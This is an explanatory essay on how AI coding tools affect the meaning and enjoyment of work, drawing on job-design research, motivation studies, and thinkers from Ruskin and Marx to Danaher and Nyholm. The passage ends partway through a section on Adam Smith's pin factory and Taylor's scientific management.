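# Meaning and enjoyment of work when AI does part of it: craft, results and the pressure to produce faster

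## What people get from work besides pay

Most people get more than pay from their work. They may enjoy doing it, take pride in the results, or believe that it helps someone. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in many jobs, which changes these benefits as well as the output. Researchers have studied this change most closely in programming.

Two hypothetical programmers, Ruth and Daniel, have the same employer and the same pay, and both use the same AI tool, which writes working code from a description in plain English. Ruth is delighted because she has a list of features she wants customers to have, and she now gets through it in a third of the time. Daniel finishes just as many features but is miserable, because working out how to write them was the part of the week he looked forward to, and he now spends those hours reading code the tool wrote.

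Ruth and Daniel are invented, though programmers who wrote essays about AI in 2025 and 2026 described a divide much like theirs. Daniel is a process-oriented worker, someone who gets satisfaction mainly from solving, making and refining, while Ruth is a product-oriented worker, who gets it mainly from the finished result and its use. These are the ends of a scale, and most people fall somewhere between them. The same person can also move along the scale in an afternoon. Daniel may love designing an algorithm and not care who writes its configuration file.

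### Enjoyment, job satisfaction, meaning and liking a tool

Surveys about AI at work measure several different things, and much confusion comes from treating a measure of one as a measure of another.

Enjoyment is a feeling people have while they work, so researchers ask how often they have it. *On the Unhappiness of Software Developers* (Graziotin, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used a standard questionnaire that lists six pleasant and six unpleasant kinds of feeling. Respondents rate how often they had each one in the past four weeks, from 1 (very rarely or never) to 5 (very often or always), and the score is the pleasant total minus the unpleasant total.

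Job satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of the job. In *Effects of changes in job characteristics on work attitudes and behaviors*, Hackman, Pearce and Wolfe (1978) had bank clerks rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "Generally speaking, I am very satisfied with this job." Answers to such a statement depend partly on pay, managers and colleagues, which a new tool may not change.

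Meaningful work is work that the worker finds worth doing, or that is worth doing by some other standard. A questionnaire can measure only the worker's own view. *Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) defines meaningfulness as the degree to which a person experiences the job as "generally meaningful, valuable, and worthwhile". In Hackman and Oldham's questionnaire, the Job Diagnostic Survey, people agree or disagree that their work is very meaningful to them. Many people would agree with that about a job they do not enjoy, as a nurse might on a bad night shift.

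Tool satisfaction, or how much a person likes a tool, is poor evidence of how much they like their job. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked engineers how disappointed they would be to lose their AI tools. They also cite the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 60% of developers viewed AI tools favourably in 2025, down from over 70% in earlier years. Neither question is about the job. Daniel could truthfully say that losing his AI tool would be a disaster because he could no longer meet his deadlines, and still like his job less than he did before he had the tool.

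### The job characteristics model

What makes a job satisfying in itself? Hackman and Oldham's answer, the job characteristics model, has drawn more research than any other theory of job design. It picks out five features of a job:

- skill variety: how many different skills and activities the job calls for;
- task identity: whether the worker completes a whole piece of work, from beginning to end, with a visible outcome;
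- task significance: how much the job affects the lives or work of other people;
- autonomy: how much freedom the worker has over scheduling and procedure;
- feedback: how clearly the work itself shows the worker how well it is going.

According to the theory, skill variety, task identity and task significance make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback lets them know what the outcome was. People who learn that they have personally done well at something they care about feel good, and want to do well again to repeat the feeling. Hackman and Oldham expected this cycle to continue only while people find the work meaningful, feel responsible for it and know the results, so someone who never finds out how the work turned out gets little from having done it well.

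They put the five features into one number, the motivating potential score:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Workers rate each feature from 1 to 7, so the score runs from 1 to 343. Before the AI tool, Daniel might rate his job 6 for skill variety, 5 for task identity, 4 for task significance, 6 for autonomy and 5 for feedback. The first three average 5, so his score is 5 × 6 × 5 = 150. If the tool takes over so much of the coding that skill variety drops to 3, the average falls to 4 and the score to 120. If instead the tool leaves his skills in use but his manager dictates when and how he must use it, so that autonomy drops from 6 to 3, the score falls to 75. Losing control over how he works therefore lowers Daniel's score more than losing a good part of the skilled work.

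That last step depends on multiplying the ratings, which research has not supported, though the model's list of job features has held up better. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) found no evidence for multiplying and recommended simply adding the ratings. If they are added, Daniel's total falls from 26 to 23 after either change, and autonomy no longer carries extra weight.

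The original test covered 658 employees in 62 different jobs at seven organisations. The motivating potential score correlated at 0.43 with general job satisfaction and at 0.58 with satisfaction about personal growth, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It correlated at only 0.24 with supervisors' ratings of how well people worked. Part of that gap may arise because employees rated their jobs and their satisfaction in the same questionnaire, and someone in a good mood will rate both higher. Later evidence still supports the link with satisfaction. *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) pooled 259 studies with 219,625 participants and found that motivating features of this kind explained 34% of the variation in job satisfaction. Social features of the job explained a further 17%, and working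 conditions 4%.

Correlations can't show whether good jobs make people satisfied or satisfied people describe their jobs more favorably, but experiments can help. Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) describe several in which callers collecting pledges by telephone won more of them than a control group did after learning how their work helps other people. The study closest to this report's subject is one Hackman and colleagues ran in a large city bank in 1974, when a department moved its records from a huge card file to computer tape. The bank redesigned the clerks' jobs purely to suit the new system, without considering motivation. The researchers surveyed the clerks two months before the change and again about five months after it.

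The same technology made some jobs richer and others simpler. Among groups of clerks who moved together from one job to another, five got more varied and independent work, twelve got simpler and more routine work, and five got work that was about as motivating as before. General satisfaction rose by 0.32 points on the seven-point scale where jobs became richer and fell by 0.91 where they became simpler. It also fell by 0.36 in the groups whose jobs had barely changed, so some of the discontent had other causes. The groups were small (ten clerks in the richer jobs, 25 in the simpler ones), and the jobs that started out worst tended to improve. Still, the study followed real changes that management had made for unrelated reasons, which is rare.

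The bank study also bears on whether people like Ruth and people like Daniel want different things from a job. Hackman and Oldham measured something close to this, growth need strength, which is how much a person would like "stimulating and challenging work" and similar conditions. It is not the same distinction, since Ruth may want challenge as much as Daniel does and find it in customers' problems. Clerks with strong growth needs reacted more to the changes in their jobs, but few of the differences were statistically reliable, and even clerks with weak growth needs did not become less satisfied when their jobs got richer. However, supervisors' ratings of the clerks with weak growth needs tended to improve when their jobs got simpler. Among clerks with strong growth needs, those whose jobs improved were absent more often, which the researchers could not explain. Boonzaier and colleagues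 later concluded that there was serious doubt about whether growth needs change how people respond to a job. The older research is therefore good evidence that people on average prefer varied work over which they have some control, but weaker evidence that they can be sorted into types by what they want from work.

### Intrinsic motivation and flow

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan studied intrinsic motivation, which is wanting to do an activity for itself and not for pay or praise. In 1971 Deci published an experiment on how money affects it. Students spent three sessions on Soma, a puzzle whose blocks fit together into many shapes. In the second session, half the students earned a dollar for each shape they built. During each session Deci left the room for eight minutes, with magazines on the table, while an observer timed how long each student kept working on the puzzle.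 The paid students played longer while the money was on offer, but once it stopped they played less than they had at the start. The unpaid students did not show that drop. With only twelve students in each group, the difference was statistically borderline.

Many others ran similar experiments. In 1999 Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner pooled 128 experiments and concluded that rewards which people expect for doing or finishing a task reduce their later interest in it, while praise increases it. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had pooled much of the same literature five years earlier and found the harm to be slight and confined to a few conditions. The two groups argued for years over which experiments should be pooled together. Deci and Ryan's explanation, self-determination theory, is that people need to feel that they act by their own choice (autonomy), that they are good at what they do (competence)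 and that they have ties to others (relatedness). A reward that feels like control weakens the sense of autonomy, while praise strengthens the sense of competence. The theory does not imply that salaries as such are harmful, and results from laboratory puzzles may not carry over to a career. For someone like Daniel, the theory suggests that it matters whether he chose to hand the coding over and whether he still feels that his own ability got the job done.

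Flow is deep absorption in a task, in which one loses track of time. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi developed the idea in the 1970s from interviews with people such as rock climbers, chess players and surgeons, who described the experience in very similar words. He thought it arises when the goal is clear, the person can see at once how each move turned out, and the task's difficulty roughly matches the person's skill. People get anxious when a task is too hard and bored when it is too easy.

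To test this outside sport and games, Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to 78 working adults and signalled them at random moments for a week. At each signal, they wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. They reported moments of high challenge and high skill far more often at work than in leisure, and felt better in those moments. Yet they also wished more often at work that they were doing something else. One weakness is that the study counted any moment of high challenge and high skill as flow, whether or not the person was absorbed.

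Later surveys of programmers also use "flow" loosely. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) ask respondents whether they agree with "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed", which is close to Csikszentmihalyi's meaning. Vella and Blincoe define flow for their respondents as being able to work seamlessly and concentrate without interruption. A programmer who calmly approves one AI suggestion after another might have flow by the second definition but not the first.

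### The Lego experiment

Flow and intrinsic motivation concern the activity itself. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) kept the task the same and varied what happened to the result.

Forty male Harvard students came in one at a time to build Bionicles, Lego figures of 40 pieces each. The first figure took about ten minutes. Students earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, down to 2 cents for the twentieth and any after it. Before each figure, the student heard how much he had earned so far and how much the next one would pay, then chose whether to build it or stop.

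Twenty of the students were in what the researchers called the Meaningful condition. Each figure they finished stayed on the desk, and the experimenter handed over a new box of pieces, so the figures accumulated. The other twenty were in the Sisyphus condition, named after the king in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill for ever. Each of them had just two boxes. While the student worked on one figure, the experimenter took the previous one apart and put the pieces back in its box for the student to rebuild. The figures were all identical, so neither group had more variety, and the experimenter kept a visible count for both.

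Students in the Meaningful group, whose figures stayed on the desk, built 10.6 on average and earned $14.40. Those in the Sisyphus group, whose figures were taken apart, built 7.2 and earned $11.52. The median student stopped when the next figure would have paid $1.01 in the Meaningful group and $1.40 in the Sisyphus group, so it took about 40% more money per figure to keep a typical student building when the figures were taken apart. Quick builders in the Meaningful group built many more figures than slow ones, but in the Sisyphus group speed had no clear relation to how long a student kept going, although quick builders stood to earn more per hour in both groups.

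A companion experiment used an even duller task, finding pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of random letters. MIT students earned 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each further one. One group wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked the sheets over and filed them. These students completed 9.03 sheets on average. A second group saw the experimenter put their sheets unread onto a tall stack, and they completed 6.77. A third group saw their sheets go straight into a shredder and completed 6.34, only slightly fewer than the second group. The last two groups could have cheated, the third without any risk, so students who cared only about money should have kept going longest when their sheets were shredded.

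Ariely and colleagues take this as evidence that people will work for less when the work has some point or when somebody acknowledges it, and that very little of either is enough. If they are right, workers lose something when a change makes their task pointless, even if their pay stays the same. However, the samples were small and came from two elite universities, and each session lasted an hour or two. Participants whose work was taken apart in front of them may have felt insulted, which is different from finding the work meaningless. The researchers measured how long people would keep working for falling pay, but did not ask whether they had enjoyed the work.

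The result has an unexpected implication for Ruth and Daniel. Every student in the Lego study did all of the building himself, yet many became discouraged when the product disappeared. Even people who like making things seem to need the product to remain afterward. AI creates the reverse case, in which the worker has the product but did not build it, and the experiment did not test that.

### Programmers and their tools

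*Motivation and Satisfaction of Software Engineers* (França, da Silva and Sharp, 2019), a study from before AI could write much code, distinguishes between motivation and satisfaction, which managers tend to confuse. Its theory draws on interviews, diaries and documents collected over 11 months at four software organisations in Recife, Brazil. Motivation is a forward-looking desire to work, which shows in engagement and focus and directly affects how well a person performs. Satisfaction is a pleasant emotional reaction to what has already happened in the job, which shows as happiness and affects things like attendance and whether people intend to stay. A programmer can be happy in a comfortable job and put little effort into it, or be absorbed in a problem at a company she is about to leave. Four organisations in one city are too few to test the theory, but the distinction is useful for understanding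 studies, discussed later, that find output and mood moving in different directions.

França and colleagues also describe older research by Daniel Couger and Robert Zawacki. Their American survey, later repeated in nine other countries, suggested that computer staff need different things from a job than the general population does. Many of them also seem to enter flow easily. In a survey cited by Mali and colleagues, about 73% of 684 open-source developers said that they always or frequently lost track of time while programming. Open-source developers publish their code for anyone to use, often unpaid, so they are probably fonder of programming than most programmers.

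The largest study of what makes programmers unhappy is by Graziotin and colleagues. They e-mailed more than 30,000 people who had been active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and got 1,318 complete responses. Respondents averaged 9.05 on a scale of pleasant minus unpleasant feelings that runs from −24 to 24, which made them somewhat happier than most other groups that had taken the same test. The researchers sorted the free-text answers about bad experiences into 219 causes. Being stuck on a problem was the most common, but it came up in only about one response in seven (186 mentions). Time pressure came second with 152 mentions and bad code third with 107. Dull or repetitive tasks came sixth with 60.

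AI could ease or worsen each of the three most common causes of unhappiness. A tool that gets people unstuck would relieve the most common one. Yet programmers in another study that Mali and colleagues cite rated finding and fixing bugs as more satisfying than their work in general, and wanted to stay involved even where software could do the repairs. Getting unstuck without help is apparently a large part of the pleasure, and people have to get stuck first to feel it. AI's effect on time pressure depends on what employers do with the hours it saves. Respondents' complaints about bad code were almost entirely about code that other people had written, and someone who works with an AI spends much more of the day with code they did not write. *Happiness and the productivity of software engineers* (2019), a later account of the same survey, adds that respondents often blamed managers who had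 ordered shortcuts to save time.

How much more depends on the kind of tool. Code completion, as in the first versions of GitHub Copilot, proposes the next few lines while the programmer types. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions or drafts a passage that the programmer then fits into the program. With both of these coding assistants, the programmer still works on the code. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task, including changing files and running tests, and returns the result for review.

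## Arguments that craft matters, from Ruskin to the present

Daniel still has his job and his pay, but he has lost the part of the work he liked. Critics of the nineteenth-century factory made a similar complaint on behalf of masons and nail-makers. They thought workers were not only unhappy but wronged when an economy took the thought and skill out of their work, even if it fed them well.

### Ruskin, Marx and Morris

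John Ruskin, in *The Nature of Gothic* (1853), tried to explain why the carving on medieval cathedrals is so rough. Ruskin was an English art critic, and he thought the roughness was to the builders' credit. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A workman can learn to copy a given line quickly and with perfect precision, but if you ask him to think of a better line, he hesitates and makes mistakes.
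2. Anyone who insists on perfect work must therefore stop the workman from thinking, and so use him as a tool.
3. It matters more that the workman thinks than that the product is perfect.
4. Buyers should therefore give up any cheapness, convenience or beauty that they can get only by degrading the workman.

In Ruskin's account, Greek master masons gave their workmen only geometrical ornament, which the workmen could carve faultlessly. Medieval builders let ordinary masons carve goblins and monsters of their own and accepted the faults. The factories of Ruskin's day restricted workers even more than the Greeks had, because a worker might spend his life making the heads of nails. "It is not, truly speaking, the labor that is divided; but the men", Ruskin wrote. He thought that people who get no pleasure from their work come to see money as the only source of pleasure, and that this explained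 the unrest of the time better than hunger did.

Ruskin's evidence was the carvings, but a rough goblin may show that a mason had a free hand without showing that he enjoyed his work. Ruskin also claimed that English workmen endured a slavery far more degrading than that of Africans under the whip, at a time when the United States alone held more than three million people in slavery. The comparison is appalling, and it shows where the argument leads if freedom of thought at work is valued above every other freedom.

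The second step depends on people supplying the precision. If a machine can supply it, perhaps the workman can do the thinking and the machine can be the tool, which is how many people would describe programming with AI. But Ruskin also objected to having some people only think and others only work. He held that thought needs labour to stay healthy and labour needs thought to be happy. He wanted painters to grind their own colours and architects to work in the mason's yard. A programmer who only writes instructions and reviews the results is close to an architect who never visits the yard.

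Karl Marx had made a different argument nine years earlier, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. He argues that wage labour alienates workers in four ways. First, what the worker makes belongs to someone else, and the more he makes, the more powerful that person becomes. Marx infers that the work itself is also alien to the worker, because the product only sums up the activity that went into it. The worker does it for another person, under that person's control, and feels at home only when he is not working.

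The third step rests on Marx's view that free and conscious making defines the human species. Bees and beavers build what they immediately need, while people also make things when no need is pressing, and try to make them beautiful. Someone who works only to stay alive is therefore using the most human part of himself to get food. Lastly, workers become estranged from other people, above all from whoever owns what they make.

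Ruskin did not mind that his masons didn't own the cathedral. By Marx's account, Daniel was alienated long before he had an AI tool, because his employer owned every line of code he wrote. But Marx also says that alienated workers are unhappy in their work, and Daniel enjoyed writing that code. Marx suggests a test when he says that people shun such work like the plague once nothing forces them to do it. Many open-source programmers write code unpaid in their free time, so programming itself passes this test, though programming jobs may not. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre's pager study found more mixed results for jobs in general.

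The third step is the hardest to accept. Even if only humans make things freely and beautifully, it does not follow that a good human life needs much of this work, since some things that only humans do matter little to living well.

Marx's manuscripts were not published until 1932, so neither Ruskin nor William Morris could have read them. Morris, a designer and socialist who admired Ruskin, gave the most practical version of the case in his 1884 lecture "Useful Work versus Useless Toil". He attacked the belief that all work is good for the person who does it. He argued that work is worth doing if it offers hope of rest, of a useful product and of pleasure in the work itself, and he called all other work slaves' work. The rest must be long enough to enjoy and free from anxiety, and the product must be something that a person who is neither a fool nor an ascetic would want. The pleasure comes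 from using mind and body to make a thing that exists because the worker wills it. Two years later, Morris wrote that this pleasure "increases in proportion to the freedom and individuality of the work".

Morris would have wanted Ruth and Daniel each to have more than one hope, and he would also have asked about their rest. He thought employers used so-called labour-saving machines to increase profits, which turned skilled workers into unskilled ones and made the people who tended the machines work harder. If life ever became easy under that system, he thought, employers would find a way to make it hard again. In a fairer society, people would use machines to shorten unattractive work, and would use them less once they had learned to enjoy working by hand.

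Morris admitted that pleasant work would make some goods dearer, and accepted that as long as nobody had to work longer hours as a result. Those who did the roughest jobs would do them for the shortest spells. If a job could never be anything but a torment, he suggested leaving it undone to see whether any disaster followed. He could accept higher prices and undone jobs because he believed that much of the work of his day was waste, such as making luxuries for the rich or competing to sell things. If he overestimated the waste, his programme would be much more expensive than he supposed.

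### Goods that only the activity can give

Suppose Daniel's employer offers him two extra weeks of holiday to make up for the coding he no longer does. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason to think this is not a fair exchange, though it might be if Daniel had lost only some pleasure.

MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no desire to learn it but badly wants candy. He gives the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as the child plays only for candy, the child has no reason not to cheat if cheating will work. In time, with luck, the child starts to care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and cheating would then defeat only the child.

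The candy is an external good, like the money and status adults get in the same way, because there is always some other way to get such things. The strategic imagination is an internal good, because nobody can have it without playing chess or a game very like it. If Daniel's work gave him internal goods, a holiday can't replace them, although it may be worth having for other reasons. Keith Breen points out in a book on MacIntyre's work that MacIntyre calls external goods genuine goods. He also accepts that farming and fishing aim at both kinds, and that no such activity lasts long without the external kind.

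MacIntyre's example of portrait painting shows that internal goods can include the product of work as well as the process. *Missing the point?* (2026), an essay on his distinction between internal and external goods, explains that the internal goods of painting include both excellent portraits and the life of a painter. If programming works the same way, a well-made program is an internal good, and Ruth can care about it as much as Daniel does. Only her bonus is external. She may miss out on the programmer's equivalent of the painter's life, but she does not seem to want it.

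MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, which people develop further by trying to meet them. He counts farming and architecture as practices, but not planting turnips or bricklaying. Ruskin would surely have objected to excluding bricklaying. By MacIntyre's definition, software engineering might be a practice even if writing individual lines of code is not, which would fit the view that AI only moves the craft to a higher level.

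MacIntyre adds that people with no experience of a practice cannot judge its internal goods. That may be why a manager who has never programmed can honestly fail to see what Daniel has lost. The claim also serves Daniel's interests, since it makes programmers like him the only judges of how much their own enjoyment is worth.

In *The Craftsman* (2008), the sociologist Richard Sennett extends the idea of craft well beyond handwork and treats pride in one's work as the reward for skill and commitment. He describes a carpenter, a laboratory technician and a visiting conductor whose work is not yet right. The carpenter could sell more furniture if he worked faster, and the technician could hand her problem back to her boss. The conductor keeps rehearsing as the session runs towards overtime, which will cost the orchestra's manager extra wages. Sennett calls all three craftsmen because they are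 dedicated to good work for its own sake.

From there Sennett argues that everyone has some capacity for craftsmanship, and that competition alone is a poor way to get good work. If both are true, an employer who rewards only speed wastes ability and gets worse results. Sennett concedes that dedication to craft can also leave people obsessive and frustrated. The orchestra's manager also has a point, because the conductor is pursuing excellence with somebody else's money. It is hard to say how much he may spend without knowing how the extra hour affects the concert.

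### Programmers on their own craft

In 1959 the editors of a leading computing journal wrote that programming had to turn from an art into a disciplined science. Donald Knuth (1974), in his Turing Award lecture, replied that it should remain an art as well. He argued that programming is an art because it applies accumulated knowledge to the world, takes skill and ingenuity, and produces beautiful things. He said that some programs are elegant and that it is possible to write noble and even magnificent ones.

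Knuth ended by claiming that programmers who subconsciously see themselves as artists enjoy their work and do it better. He offered no data for this. Hackman and Oldham found a weak link between motivating jobs and supervisors' ratings, which suggests that any gain in quality may be modest.

Two other remarks in the lecture read differently now that AI writes code. Knuth urged designers of programming tools to make them a pleasure to use, and observed that a person will enjoy wiping a dining table every day if it is beautifully designed and made of fine hardwood. He was right that a good tool can make a routine task pleasant, but an AI tool also does the task itself. Knuth also defined science as knowledge that people understand well enough to teach to a computer, so that turning an art into a science means learning to automate it. He assumed that people would have to understand a skill before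 they could automate it. AI companies have since automated much of programming by training models on huge numbers of examples, without first working out what good programmers know.

Frederick Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about managing large software projects, asked why programming is fun and named five joys:

- making things, especially things of one's own design, as a child enjoys making a mud pie;
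- making things that are useful to other people;
- fitting together complicated, puzzle-like objects and watching them work;
- always learning, because the task never quite repeats itself;
- working in a medium so easy to shape that the programmer, like a poet, builds almost out of pure thought.

The second joy is Ruth's, and a coding agent gives her more of it. Daniel's is probably the third, which is diminished most when the agent fits the parts together. An agent could increase or reduce the fifth. Describing a program in English and getting it back is about as close to building out of thought as anyone has come, but the agent may return something other than what the programmer had in mind, which makes the medium harder to shape than code was. Brooks also lists the woes of the craft, including hunting for small bugs and depending on other people's badly made programs. An agent can take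 over much of the bug hunting, but it can also leave programmers depending on more badly made code.

Readers may object when people with interesting, well-paid jobs write about the joys of their work. Most jobs have never offered anything on Brooks's list, so why should a cleaner or a call-centre worker care what happens to Daniel? This is hard to answer as an argument about priorities, because if money and political attention are limited, people whose work is dull, dangerous and badly paid have a better claim to both. But it doesn't show that Daniel has lost nothing, and it overlooks that Ruskin and Morris were themselves objecting to the lack of craft in most jobs. Ruskin was writing about the man who makes nail heads, and Morris complained early in his lecture that society shares work out so unequally.

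### The goods of work and the use of free time

In *The goods of work (other than money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog develop that grievance into a theory of justice. They name four goods besides pay that people look for in work. The first, excellence, covers both developing a skill and what the skill produces. The others are contributing to society, belonging to a community of rough equals who work together, and gaining recognition.

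A job can supply any one of these goods without the others. Gheaus and Herzog's example of excellence alone is the young Marx, who worked on difficult ideas while lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether they would help anyone. A gravedigger who works alone contributes something necessary and may get none of the other goods. People who make cheap decorations may have a strong community and little else. These examples are a useful correction to Ruskin and Knuth, who write as though skilled work were the only thing a job could give beyond wages.

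Gheaus and Herzog argue that many people want these goods as an essential part of their lives and that money cannot buy them. Most adults have to work for a living, and work takes so much of their time that they have little chance of getting these goods elsewhere. They conclude that a labour market that needlessly prevents people from having them is unjust. While free time remains short, a just society must also fairly distribute the chances to have them at work.

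One objection to the last step is that people can pursue craft in their leisure. Daniel could write code by hand on Saturdays, as others bake bread or restore old cars. Gheaus and Herzog reply that excellence takes long, sustained effort, and that someone with a full-time job and children has little time for it. A job can also leave people too tired for anything demanding afterwards. Gheaus and Herzog concede that their case would weaken if people worked much shorter hours, and further still if everyone received a basic income, meaning a regular, unconditional payment from the state.

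This reply works better for some crafts than for others. A surgeon cannot operate in her spare time, but a programmer needs only a laptop, so the reply has more force against Daniel than against most skilled workers. Its force also depends on who gets the hours that AI saves. If his employer gave Daniel Fridays off, he could spend them on the programming he misses. If the employer asks for more features instead, he has no extra time at home to make up for the craft he has lost at work.

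A hobby may also lack the job's usefulness to other people. In *Good Work*, Jens Jørund Tyssedal criticises Gheaus and Herzog for treating social contribution as just one good in a list. He argues that most people will want to realise themselves through work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, a program that nobody needs is a poor substitute for one that customers use, even if it is just as hard to write. The hobby may give Daniel Brooks's first joy, making things, without the second, making things that are useful to other people, and he may find that he wanted both.

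### Automation and achievement

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, by four games to one. Lee retired three years later, saying he would not be at the top even if he became number one. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, begin with his story and argue that automation threatens to have a similar effect in ordinary jobs.

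Their first premise is that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful. How much a person has achieved depends on how valuable the result is, how far it came from their own actions rather than luck, how much effort or other commitment it took, and whether they did it voluntarily. Automation tends to leave people with less valuable tasks, demand less of them, and break the link between their actions and the result. It therefore creates "achievement gaps", where people can no longer achieve what they used to.

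The size of the gap depends on what people still do. Some maintain the machines, and Danaher and Nyholm compare them to a musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but is not part of the performance. Others follow a machine's orders, like a warehouse worker who walks the route that software has planned. People who design the work and direct the machines lose the least, though few workers get such jobs. Even they can lose something if the machine works out how to reach the goal. AlphaGo's designers did not think of its winning moves, and a programmer's coding agent may find a solution that the programmer would not have found.

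Cost is the most doubtful of the four conditions. Danaher and Nyholm themselves say that an opera could be a great achievement even if Mozart found it easy to write, and that finding an easier way to do something can also be an achievement. They add that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Once a tool can write the code, Daniel's insistence on writing it by hand begins to look like arbitrary difficulty, unless he learns something from it or the program turns out better.

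Lucas Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates two claims in Danaher and Nyholm's argument. The weaker claim, that automation removes some achievements, is hard to deny. The stronger claim is that it leaves people with fewer achievements overall, and to support it Danaher and Nyholm would have to show that automation destroys more opportunities than it creates. Scripter describes how automation can also make new achievements possible or replace one with another. He finds warehouse work an odd example of a job with achievements to lose, and thinks the real problem with following a machine's orders is the loss of autonomy. Ruth could be one of his cases, since she can now offer customers things she never had time to build. Scripter acknowledges that philosophy can't settle how many people gain like Ruth and how many lose like Daniel.

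Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies, including better teamwork and finding achievement outside work. The most striking is a furniture factory where machines make the tables and chairs and workers then carve decorations on them as they please. Ruskin might have seen these workers as similar to the masons he admired. Morris would have been suspicious, because he thought ornament had become another task employers imposed on workmen, who also had to pretend to enjoy it. The carvers would need real freedom and customers who wanted their carvings.

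### A preference or part of a good life

If a government taxed companies for using coding agents and spent the money on jobs in which people write code by hand, Daniel would gain, but Ruth could no longer afford to build some features. Many liberal philosophers hold that the state should not take Daniel's side, because it ought to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life.

Richard Arneson made this objection in 1987. He argued that in an economy that was already efficient and fair, with democratic workplaces, the state should not do more to give people meaningful work, because that would arbitrarily favour people who care about satisfying work over people who care about other things. Gheaus and Herzog reply that existing rules already favour people who mainly want money from their jobs. But they accept that neutrality concerns the reasons for a rule, not its effects, so this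 reply does not settle the matter. They turn instead to a mild perfectionism, the view that some things make a life go better and that the state may promote them. Arneson also changed his mind, and in *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (2009) he finds it plausible that a good life includes meaningful work. However, Caleb Althorpe, in *Meaningful work, nonperfectionism, and reciprocity*, holds that any liberal who wants to bring meaningful work into a theory of justice has to answer the objection.

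Neutrality is a weaker demand on a firm than on a state, because a firm exists for particular purposes and people can leave it. But a manager's rules can still favor one worker over another. A rule that everyone must use the agent suits Ruth, and a rule that everyone must write some code by hand suits Daniel. If the manager lets each of them choose but sets targets that only someone with an agent can meet, Daniel has little real choice.

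If craft is only a preference, his wish to write code counts the same way as a wish for a shorter commute. His loss matters, but enough money or free time could make up for it, and Ruth's gain matters too. Adam Smith thought unattractive jobs have to pay more for this reason, and the students whose Lego figures the experimenter took apart did want more pay per figure. Gheaus and Herzog answer that real workers have less bargaining power than this assumes. A job can change in the middle of someone's career, when a mortgage and a family make it hard to leave.

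Even on this view, Daniel might have a claim to help. An egalitarian could tell him that he chose to care about programming and must live with the result, but Arneson thinks this excuse fails if people came to need meaningful work through prudent and responsible conduct. Daniel trained for years to do something that employers wanted, and they praised him for enjoying it.

If craft is part of a good life, higher pay does not fully compensate a worker for losing it, and his employer has a reason to protect some of it even if that reduces output. The strength of that reason depends on what else makes a life good. *Work, philosophy of* (Arneson, 1998) describes a view on which self-expression is one benefit of work among several, alongside good pay and friendly company, and none automatically comes first. On that view, an employer could rightly trade some craft for shorter hours.

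It also matters whether craft is good for people who do not want it. Gheaus and Herzog claim only that the goods of work improve people's lives "at least when desired", so by that standard Daniel has lost something but Ruth has not. Marx's view of human nature implies that Ruth is worse off too, however pleased she is. That is hard to defend when she has thought about her work, chosen how to do it and made something her customers need.

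These views also call for different evidence. Surveys of enjoyment and satisfaction can largely show who has lost out if craft is a preference, or is good only for those who want it. But if craft is good for everyone, a contented programmer may have lost it without noticing, and no satisfaction survey would reveal the loss.

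## Managers, efficiency and treating workers as means to an end

Daniel's manager can want faster work without having anything against craft. She has customers waiting and a limited budget, and the AI tool lets her team build more features for the same payroll. Employers have reorganised skilled work for the same reason for centuries, and people have argued for almost as long about what this does to the workers.

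### The pin factory and the pig-iron gang

Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describes a workshop where ten men made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith estimated that an untrained man working alone could hardly make one pin a day, and certainly not twenty. The ten together made about 48,000 a day, or 4,800 each, so dividing the work raised output per man at least 240-fold.

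Smith thought that dividing labour raised output because people get quicker at a movement they repeat all day, lose no time changing tasks, and find it easier to invent machines for a simple operation. He credited ordinary workmen with many such inventions. But much later in *The Wealth of Nations*, he wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations "has no occasion to exert his understanding", never meets a difficulty that requires invention, and generally becomes as stupid and ignorant as a human being can. Smith still wanted the extra output, and he expected governments to limit the damage, chiefly through schooling.

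Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, wanted managers to take over planning from workers, who would then carry out detailed instructions. Skilled workers often knew more about their jobs than their managers did, and Taylor believed they used this knowledge to work slowly. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he told managers to study each job with a stopwatch, work out the best way to do it, and choose and train workers to do it that way.

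Taylor's most famous example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where about 75 men carried iron bars, called pigs, weighing about 92 pounds each, up a plank into railway cars. By his account, the men each loaded 12½ tons a day, and a good man could load about 47 if he rested at the right times. Taylor offered a labourer he called Schmidt $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 to do exactly as he was told. A man with a watch stood over Schmidt all day, giving orders such as "Now pick up a pig and walk." Schmidt loaded 47½ tons. His output almost quadrupled while his pay rose by about 60%, so the wage cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to 4.

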